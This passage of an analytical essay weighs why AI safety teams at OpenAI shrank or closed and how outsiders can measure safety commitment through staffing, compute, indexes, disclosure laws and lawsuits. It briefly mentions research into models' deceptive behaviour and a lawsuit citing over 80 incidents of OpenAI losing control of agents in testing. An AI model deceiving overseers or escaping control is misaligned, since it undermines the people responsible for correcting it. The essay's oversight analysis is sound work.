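The explanations differ most in what they imply about the rest of the company. If commercial pressure was the cause, long-range research unrelated to safety should have suffered too. If the board conflict was the cause, a team's connections should have mattered more than its subject, and the effect should have faded as people moved on. If the cause was ordinary reorganisation, safety teams should have been affected no more than others, and the number of safety staff should have grown roughly as fast as the company.

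| Cause | Timing | Safety work that shrinks | Non-safety research | Total safety staff | Companies under less financial strain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial pressure | Near launches, fundraising or a listing, or as rivals catch up | Work no customer pays for, and slow tests | Cut too, if it is far from a product | Falls, or lags behind company growth | Cut less |
| Board conflict | Soon after November 2023, then fading | Teams close to Sutskever or the old board | Mostly spared, except for people on the losing side | Drops, then recovers | No similar change without a similar conflict |
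| Founder leaves | Just after the departure | Whatever the founder ran | Its teams also close when founders leave | Small drop | Much the same |
| Research disagreement | After leaders change, or change their minds | Approaches the leaders doubt | Cut only where leaders doubt it | Steady, but moved to other approaches | Depends on leaders' views |
| Suspected leaks | After a leak or contact with outsiders | Jobs with secrets or outside contacts | Loses people too | Down by a few | Much the same |
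| Rivals' job offers | When rivals expand or new labs start | Skills that rivals want | Loses people too, perhaps more | Falls at one company, rises at another | Lose fewer, because they can match pay |
| Wish to speak freely | When publishing rules tighten | Policy and forecasting | Little effect | Slow decline | Depends on publishing rules |
| Ordinary reorganisation | Any time, especially in company-wide reshuffles | No particular kind | Changes just as often | Grows with the company | Much the same, if growing as fast |

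If rich companies cut safety too, as Microsoft did, that counts against a shortage of money as the cause, but not against competition.

### Superalignment

The staff numbers are the best evidence against ordinary reorganisation. Kokotajlo estimates that OpenAI's AGI safety group fell from about 30 people to 16 during 2024. If it had grown at the same rate as the whole company between late 2023 and late 2024, it would have reached about 66. The estimate is rough, but it would have to be very wrong for normal turnover in a growing company to explain the drop.

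Commercial pressure, the board conflict and a disagreement about research are much harder to tell apart, because any of them would explain why this group shrank when it did. Superalignment worked on a problem that no customer had, one of its two leaders had recently voted to fire the chief executive, and its bosses preferred testing current models. GPT-4o came out the same week both leaders resigned.

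The team's access to compute helps a little in telling these explanations apart. Four people who worked on or closely with the team told The New Yorker that it received between 1% and 2% of the company's compute, and one researcher said most of this was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips. Researchers believed that OpenAI was saving the better hardware for work that made money, which the company disputes. When Leike complained, Murati reportedly told him to stop pressing, saying the commitment had never been realistic.

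If Murati was right about that, the shortage began when the promise was made, four months before the board fired Altman, so the board conflict could have made it worse but couldn't have started it. Her reported answer also sounds more like that of an executive with too few chips than of someone who thought the research was bad. That fits commercial pressure better, although a research lab with no products could also promise more than it had.

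Later events suggest that commercial pressure was not the main cause. The pressure on OpenAI was far greater in 2026 than in 2024, so if it had been the main cause, alignment research should have stayed small. But according to roon, the alignment team had become one of the largest research programmes at OpenAI, with some of the most compute. thezvi objects that this is mostly "mundane alignment", which improves current models and would be worth doing for business reasons anyway. roon considers it the same kind of work Superalignment did, such as looking for deceptive behaviour.

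They may both be right, since Leike had always expected his team's techniques to help with the next model. But research on catching a model in a lie is some distance from what most customers pay for, and its growth is moderate evidence that something besides money was wrong in 2024. (As an employee on the team, roon is well placed to know, and not neutral.)

Comparing companies doesn't show which explanation is right either. Google DeepMind was adding a team for AGI safety in early 2024, but that could be because Google had far more money than OpenAI or because, unlike OpenAI, it hadn't just been through a failed attempt to remove its chief executive.

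### Mission Alignment

The evidence rules out more of the other explanations in this case. OpenAI closed the team more than two years after the board conflict. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, stayed at the company for another five months with a new title and later testified for OpenAI against Musk, so neither a founder's exit nor a grudge explains the closure well. No report mentions a leak. OpenAI described the team as "a support function to help employees and the public understand our mission", according to Data Phoenix, and said its members had moved to similar work in other roles.

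Ordinary reorganisation fits the evidence best, partly because OpenAI hired a new head of Preparedness in the same month, which would be strange if the company were retreating from safety in general. Commercial pressure remains possible. OpenAI began testing advertisements that month, and a team responsible for reminding people of its charitable mission could have become awkward. But nobody has reported that anyone at OpenAI saw the team that way.

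### Preparedness

For Preparedness, the two leading explanations, ordinary reorganisation and commercial pressure, overlap almost completely. The July 2026 change came as OpenAI prepared to list its shares. The company was also cutting products and replacing sales executives in the same period, which critics of the commercial-pressure explanation can fairly cite. But if a company reorganises everything because it is about to sell shares, the reorganisation is both ordinary and commercially driven, so changes in other departments support both explanations equally.

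Most of the remaining causes explain this case poorly. The board conflict was almost three years old, and Scandinaro had joined only that February. He moved to another job inside OpenAI, so no rival had hired him away. The firings over sensitive information came two months later. His departure as head may have mattered, but Preparedness work had already continued after two earlier heads left. A change in research priorities is possible, since his new subject was AI that improves itself, but that doesn't suggest OpenAI's leaders think the danger is remote.

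The kind of work that shrank would be better evidence than the timing. Commercial pressure should have led to shorter or fewer tests for catastrophic risks, especially where a bad result might delay a launch. Instead, OpenAI slowed one model within weeks and shelved another launch in October, which fits a reorganisation that mostly reassigned the work rather than ending it.

### How causes combine

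Most of Kahn's sources said Superalignment's compute shortage worsened after the board conflict, while one traced it to the team's start. Both accounts can be true. Competition with product teams for chips could have kept Superalignment's share low from the beginning, and the shortage could have worsened once Sutskever no longer had the standing to protect that share.

It is pointless to ask how much of the damage each cause did. To see why, suppose a long-term research team at Alder, the hypothetical lab, wants 100 chips.

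| | Chief scientist backs the team | Nobody senior backs the team |
|---|---|---|
| Chips are plentiful | 100 | 80 |
| Products need the chips | 60 | 10 |

The team loses 40 chips from scarcity alone and 20 from losing its backer alone, but 90 when both happen. The extra 30 can't be assigned to either cause, because the team loses them only when both are present. A critic could truthfully say that the team would have had 80 chips if products had not needed them, and the company could reply, also truthfully, that the team would have had 60 if its leader had not fallen out with the chief executive.

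The order of events proves little. In the six months before OpenAI closed Superalignment, it fired and rehired its chief executive, Sam Altman, dismissed two researchers, launched GPT-4o and lost both of the team's leaders. Any of these events can look like the cause to someone who already suspects it. The order we can see may also differ from the real one, because companies decide things before they announce them. And an older dispute about safety could have contributed to both Altman's removal and the team's decline, without one leading to the other.

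Comparing the safety team with another group at OpenAI would be more useful than a better timeline. Ideally, the other group would have done long-range research unrelated to safety, with no product in sight, and had no ties to Sutskever. If that group also lost compute in the winter of 2023, commercial pressure becomes much more likely as the main cause. If it kept its compute, the board conflict and the disagreement over research become more plausible explanations.

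## What outsiders can measure, and what disclosure can show

AI companies rarely publish the staff and compute figures needed to compare a safety team with another research group. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI, asked nine companies how many full-time technical staff their safety teams had. Five returned the survey, and only the Chinese developer Z.ai gave a number, "10+".

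OpenAI answered that Johannes Heidecke and Mia Glaese led its safety research, and it put Preparedness first in a list of subteams and projects. The institute published the index in July 2026. Heidecke left that month, and OpenAI had also changed Preparedness by the end of the month, so even this specific answer was out of date within weeks.

### Staff and compute

Headcount measures how many people have safety as their main job. A company can look this up, but outsiders learn it only when someone discloses it, as Zico Kolter did in court in May 2026 when he put OpenAI's total at about 200. This is the best recent figure for a frontier lab, but it can't show a rise or a fall because nobody has published an earlier count made in the same way. A company can also change the number without changing the work, for example by starting to count engineers who filter a chatbot's answers or by no longer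 counting alignment researchers who have joined a training team.

The survey's wording would avoid some of these problems, because it asked companies to count each person once, by main team, and to separate product safety from longer-range research. If companies answered the survey every year, outsiders would have a fairly good record of how the balance was changing.

A safety team's share of compute shows how much a company will give up for safety, but no frontier lab publishes it, so only insiders can see it. The most recent figure for a whole team is two years old and comes from anonymous researchers, who said Superalignment received 1% to 2% of OpenAI's compute. OpenAI has since estimated that its monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it checks, but that covers only one kind of safety work.

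The share of compute a company devotes to safety can mislead even when it is accurate. If the company's total compute quadruples while the safety share falls from 10% to 5%, its safety researchers have twice as much compute. The share also depends on what the company counts as safety. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests makes it both safer and easier to sell, so a company that counts all such training could report a large share while devoting almost no compute to problems that future models might pose.

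### Papers, tests and system cards

Safety publications are the easiest indicator to count because they are public. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) found 80 relevant papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covered 1,178 safety and reliability papers from companies and universities. It found that the companies were concentrating more on alignment and pre-release testing, and less on problems such as bias in models already in use. That fits the closure of the product-ethics teams at Microsoft and Meta, although a change in what companies publish could have other causes.

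Papers are a slow indicator because researchers often finish them long after starting the work. A lab could close a team in May and still publish the team's results in December. Companies also decide what their researchers can publish, and Miles Brundage left OpenAI partly over limits on what he could publish.

A raw count of the items on a company's safety page mixes very different things. OpenAI's page lists nine items from 7 October to 9 November 2026. One announces a cybersecurity product, one is an addendum to a system card, and another introduces protections for teenagers. Judging by their titles, only about two concern detecting or stopping misbehaving models.

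Outsiders learn mostly from leaks how long testers had with a model before its release. The latest figure is from April 2025, when the Financial Times reported that some testers of o3 had less than a week. Software now runs some of the tests, so the number of days is hard to interpret without knowing what the testers did in that time.

It also matters which version they tested. The Future of Life Institute asked companies whether they had released the same version of their latest flagship model that went through the final safety tests. Anthropic, Meta and Z.ai said yes. Google said it had made very minor changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro after testing, which the summary in its model card did not mention. (The answer printed for OpenAI is Google's, word for word, apparently by mistake.)

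Anyone can check whether a system card came out with a model and compare it with the previous card, but the company decides which releases need one. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a card, saying it was not a frontier model. But Obsolete pointed out that OpenAI had released its research tool Deep Research weeks before publishing its safety report, which called the tool a frontier model. Google had not published a safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro at the time either, so a missing card is weak evidence about any one reorganisation.

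No single figure reliably measures how complete a system card is. Length is a poor substitute, because a long card can still leave out the one test that would have caused trouble. A more useful sign of incompleteness is a test that appears in one card and is missing from the next without explanation. OpenAI's recent habit of publishing addenda makes such omissions harder to spot, because readers have to work out which tests the company repeated and which results it carried over.

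### Release decisions and departures

When a company names a person with authority over releases, outsiders know whom to hold responsible. Published safety frameworks usually describe who decides, but the actual arrangement can be weaker than the description suggests. At OpenAI, the company's leaders can overrule the Safety Advisory Group, and the index recommends removing that power. The index also found it unclear which internal body at Google DeepMind could stop a release without executives' agreement.

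Delayed releases are perhaps the best indicator, because they show that a safety finding changed a decision, but they are also easy to hide. Fortune (2025) reported that Kolter declined to say whether OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee had ever held up a release, because its proceedings were confidential. Six months later, he testified in the Musk trial that the committee had formally requested a delay twice. OpenAI has since slowed one model and shelved another launch.

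A count of delays needs context, however. A company with no delays may have very safe models, tests too weak to find problems, or enough slack in its schedule to absorb extra testing. A company whose product is late for other reasons has an incentive to attribute the delay to safety.

Outsiders learn of staff departures when people announce them, and departures can show a loss of both skill and trust. Daniel Kokotajlo's estimate that OpenAI lost nearly half of its AGI safety researchers in 2024 is still the best figure for a whole group. For 2026 there is only a list of people who left, most of them senior. Without the turnover rate in other departments, outsiders can't tell from either how unusual the losses were.

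### What the safety index adds

For its summer 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute gathered evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, from testing for dangerous capabilities to whistleblower policies. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew. The institute averaged their grades on a scale with a maximum of 4.3.

| Company | Overall grade | Score | Winter 2025 grade | Governance and accountability |
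|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | C- |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | D- |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | Not rated | F |

The index is a useful correction to news coverage because it also examines companies that haven't had a scandal. It found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, which supports the former employees' claim that the company no longer had one.

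But it is poorly suited to detecting the closure of a safety team. None of the 37 indicators counts safety staff or compute, so a company could close a team and keep its grade as long as its policies and papers still looked good. The evidence also stops on 3 June 2026, before OpenAI's summer changes, so those changes can't explain OpenAI's fall from C+ to C.

Small differences in score mean little. The institute set no fixed weights for the indicators within each area, and the panel has gained a member since the previous edition, so a company's grade can change even if its practices don't. The institute also had to assume that official reports were truthful. Companies get credit for answering its survey and for endorsing an October 2025 statement against building superintelligence, which the institute organised. One panel member, Stuart Russell, testified for Musk against OpenAI, although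 Musk's company got an F.

Some of the survey answers reveal more than the grades do. OpenAI said it had no written policy requiring it to tell an outside authority if an unreleased model exceeded the company's own limit for unacceptable risk. It also said it was still implementing its safety framework, while Google said its own was fully in place. The difference may mean that Google is further ahead, or that OpenAI judged itself more strictly.

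### How much one report should count

Suppose an outsider thinks there is an even chance that safety work at a company has weakened over the past year. A newspaper then reports that the company has disbanded a safety team. The outsider should ask how much more likely such a report would be if the work had weakened than if it hadn't.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a report like this would appear in 40% of cases where safety work had weakened and in 25% of cases where it had not, since companies also reorganise for harmless reasons. The report is then 40/25 = 1.6 times as likely if the work has weakened. Someone who started at even odds that it had weakened would now put the odds at 1.6 to 1, a probability of 1.6/2.6, or about 62%.

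Now suppose that testers with no connection to the first story say the company has dropped several tests it used to run, and that this is three times as likely if safety work has weakened. The odds become 1.6 × 3 = 4.8 to 1, or 83%. The same evidence leaves people who started with different opinions in different places:

| Estimate before the report | After the report | After the independent evidence |
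|---|---|---|
| 20% | 29% | 55% |
| 50% | 62% | 83% |
| 80% | 86% | 95% |

A critic who starts at 80% and a defender who starts at 20% should both change their estimates only slightly after the first report.

The second piece of evidence has to be independent of the first. Many outlets repeated the Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness. Someone who counted five such articles as separate evidence would multiply the odds by 1.6 five times and arrive at 91%, even though the last four articles added almost no information.

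The Preparedness reports also show why the first account may be wrong, since OpenAI denied having disbanded the team. *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident*, an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, states without qualification that the company dissolved the team. Engadget's corrected article still referred to "staff cuts", although TNW had found no sign that anyone lost a job.

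Possible errors make a report less informative. If newspapers would also have published a mistaken report in a further 10% of cases, whether or not safety work had weakened, the chance of seeing a report becomes 50% if it had weakened and 35% if it had not. The ratio falls to about 1.4, and the estimated probability that safety work had weakened falls to 59%. The company's denial should be weighed in the same way, because a company would often deny a damaging story whether or not it was true. A denial is more informative when it includes details that others can check, and OpenAI named three subjects and the executive in charge of them.

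### Weighing former employees

Former employees often know things that nobody else will disclose, but many have interests of their own. Jan Leike went from OpenAI to Anthropic, which gains when people think OpenAI is careless. Still, working for a rival is only a weak reason to reject someone's account. Few companies employ frontier safety researchers, so someone who left one because they sincerely thought it was careless would quite likely join another.

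A former employee who still holds OpenAI stock loses money if criticism hurts the company, so that person's criticism should count for more and their praise for less. Kokotajlo had to risk most of his family's wealth to remain free to criticise the company, which makes it hard to argue that he spoke for money, though he could still have been mistaken.

The Future of Life Institute judged Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable on paper, but thought the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which bars someone from criticising the company. A lack of complaints from Meta's former safety staff is therefore weak evidence that nothing is wrong. There is also a bias in the opposite direction, because people who leave angry are more likely to write about it than people who leave for personal reasons.

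A claim that records could confirm or disprove is generally more useful than an overall judgment. OpenAI presumably has emails that would show whether managers refused Superalignment's requests for compute, but nobody could settle from records whether safety had taken "a backseat" to products.

It also helps to know what job the person did, and when. A former OpenAI employee who could not work out what the company had promised admitted that insiders can have a surprisingly narrow view. Someone from the chatbot team may know little about tests for biological weapons, and someone who left before a reorganisation can't describe what replaced the old arrangement. Testimony that damages the witness's own side is especially useful. Rosie Campbell testified for Musk but conceded that his company's approach to safety was probably worse than OpenAI's.

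### What the law makes companies disclose

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, puts its main duties on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe the company's "internal governance practices" for carrying it out and its use of outside evaluators. The law does not require a minimum number of safety staff, disclosure of headcount or compute, or an independent audit.

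SB 53 does not require a company to disclose that it has closed a safety team unless the closure requires a material change to its published framework. The company must then publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. This would probably apply if the framework named the team as the body that assesses risk, but might not if it assigned the task to "qualified staff". OpenAI's framework assigns its main decisions to the Safety Advisory Group, the company's leaders and a board committee, so the Preparedness changes may not have triggered the rule.

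A company also breaks the law if it makes materially false or misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk. It would risk a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it kept describing a disbanded team as if it still existed.

*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes an early dispute over SB 53, in which OpenAI rejects an allegation that it broke the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. SB 53 mostly holds companies to rules they have written themselves, so a company with a detailed framework has more ways to break the law than one with a vague framework.

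SB 53's whistleblower protections are stronger in some ways, but they cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees can report a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone in the company with power over them or power to investigate. Large developers must also offer an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and brief officers and directors every quarter.

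When a company breaks up a team, a researcher who moves from testing for biological weapons to improving a product may no longer be responsible for assessing catastrophic risk, and so may lose these protections for later reports just when they could be most useful. California's general whistleblower law would still cover reports of illegal conduct. The catastrophic-risk protections also apply only to reports made to listed recipients, who don't include journalists or outside testers, so they might not have covered Tomek Korbak's communications with METR.

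New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks much like California's, and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The Act doesn't require independent audits or add whistleblower protections to those in the state's general labour law. As in California, the disbanding of a safety team would probably become public only if it changed the developer's published framework.

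Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor who compares a company's conduct with its written procedures should notice if nobody is doing a task the procedures describe. An audit would be a better check than a press release, but it could come a year after the company disbands a safety team.

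The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI goes further on staffing than the California and New York laws. Companies sign it voluntarily as a way of showing that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused. Its safety chapter commits signatories to:

- assign responsibility for overseeing, managing, monitoring and checking systemic risks
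- give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and compute
- bring in independent evaluators to test models, with some exceptions
- tell workers about the whistleblower policy every year, and not retaliate against those who report systemic risks to the authorities

The code sets no minimum for staff or compute. A signatory must describe in its framework how it has divided responsibility for risk, and send updates to the EU's AI Office within five business days of confirming them. If closing a safety team changed this division, the company would have to report the change to the office. The public might never hear of it, because companies have to publish only summaries, and only where necessary.

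### Share-listing documents

OpenAI's planned share listing will require a long public document that carries legal penalties for material falsehoods. OpenAI filed confidentially in June 2026, but US rules require a company to publish its filing at least 15 days before it starts pitching the shares to investors.

Under US rules, a company going public must disclose its total number of employees and, if material, any staffing measures that managers use to run the business. It could decide that its number of safety researchers is not material. Once listed, it must promptly report the departure of a director or a top executive such as the finance chief, but usually not the departure of a head of safety.

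The section on risks may be more informative, though companies tend to list everything that could conceivably go wrong. They have to be careful in describing problems that have already occurred. In 2021 a US appeals court let shareholders pursue a case against Google's parent, Alphabet, over filings that presented security risks as hypothetical after the company had discovered a real problem. OpenAI might therefore find it hard to write that it "could" lose important safety staff without mentioning those it has already lost.

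### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is the board-level check on the company's releases. When OpenAI created it in May 2024, its members included Sam Altman and several executives. In September 2024 Altman left and the committee became a group of four directors, with Kolter as chair. By Obsolete's count, only two of the employees on the original committee were still in the same or similar jobs at OpenAI in April 2025.

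Descriptions of the committee's power differ. When OpenAI announced the committee, it wrote that the committee would oversee launches "along with the full board" and that this included the authority to delay one. In a February 2025 update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) attributed that authority to the committee without mentioning the full board. Kolter told Fortune that the committee could "request delays". These differences may not matter in practice, since few executives would want to refuse a formal request from directors, but they would matter a great deal if one did.

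The committee's role gained some legal support when OpenAI restructured in October 2025. The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) records the company's agreement with the state that the nonprofit keeps control of the new for-profit company. Not For Private Gain, a campaign that had opposed the plan, said in its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) that the nonprofit has approval rights over safety decisions and can halt a model's release. Kolter thought the agreements largely confirmed powers his committee already had.

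Not For Private Gain (2026) explained that when the directors of OpenAI's for-profit company make safety and security decisions, they must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. If ending a safety team counts as a safety decision, the directors could not approve it to make the company look leaner before a share listing. But executives can reorganise a department without asking the directors, so the rule may never apply to such a closure.

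The committee's independence also depends on information. Company leaders brief it on safety tests, so a warning that doesn't reach them may not reach the committee. Kolter can attend the for-profit board's meetings and see the information it gets about AI safety, according to Fortune, but he isn't a member. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) states that at least two nonprofit directors, including the committee's chair, must stay off the for-profit board, so the two boards can still share many members. Delaware's attorney general must also get advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance. "Corporate governance" normally refers to matters such as boards and voting rights, so the requirement probably doesn't cover closing a research team.

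### California's lawsuit

California has already shown that an investigator can learn more than OpenAI discloses voluntarily. The state subpoenaed the company at the end of September 2026 as part of its inquiry into the Hugging Face attack, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). California sued OpenAI on 16 November.

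OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Some of the undisclosed incidents may have been minor or involved details that would help attackers. But anyone relying on the public figure would have missed about two-thirds of the total.

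In the opening paragraphs of its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Department of Justice blames the attack on a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. It accuses OpenAI of breaking its internal policies and of answering subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages. These paragraphs do not mention the size of OpenAI's safety staff or the teams it has closed. *Vinyas's Shortform* (Vinyas, 2026), a summary of the complaint on the forum LessWrong, lists no allegation about staffing either.

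If the state can prove its allegations, the suit therefore supports the general claim that OpenAI neglected safety, but so far it adds no evidence on whether closing teams contributed. OpenAI replied that it had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to deal with the problem, and that the state was singling it out for something every major lab has found (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

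The fines are unlikely to matter much. The state wants $2,500 from each of the two defendants for each violation, so if a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the total would be $400,000. It could reach a far larger sum by counting differently, for example by the number of customers misled. The evidence could matter more than the fines, because to show that monitoring was inadequate, the state may need to establish who was responsible for it, how many people they had and what they told their managers. If records of this come out in court, the public would learn more about OpenAI's safety staffing from them than from any of the company's announcements so far.

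### Checklist for the next reported closure

Few of these questions will have answers on the day the news breaks.

1. Who is the original source, and which articles only repeat it? What exactly does the company deny?
2. Who now leads the work, and does that person cover all of the team's old remit?
3. How much compute did the team have, and who controls it now?
4. Who can hold a release, and who can overrule that person?
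5. Has the company changed its published safety framework, and what reason did it give?
6. Which tests in the last system card are missing from the next one?
7. Did similar teams outside safety change at the same time?
8. A year later, how many of the team's members are still at the company, and how many still work on safety?
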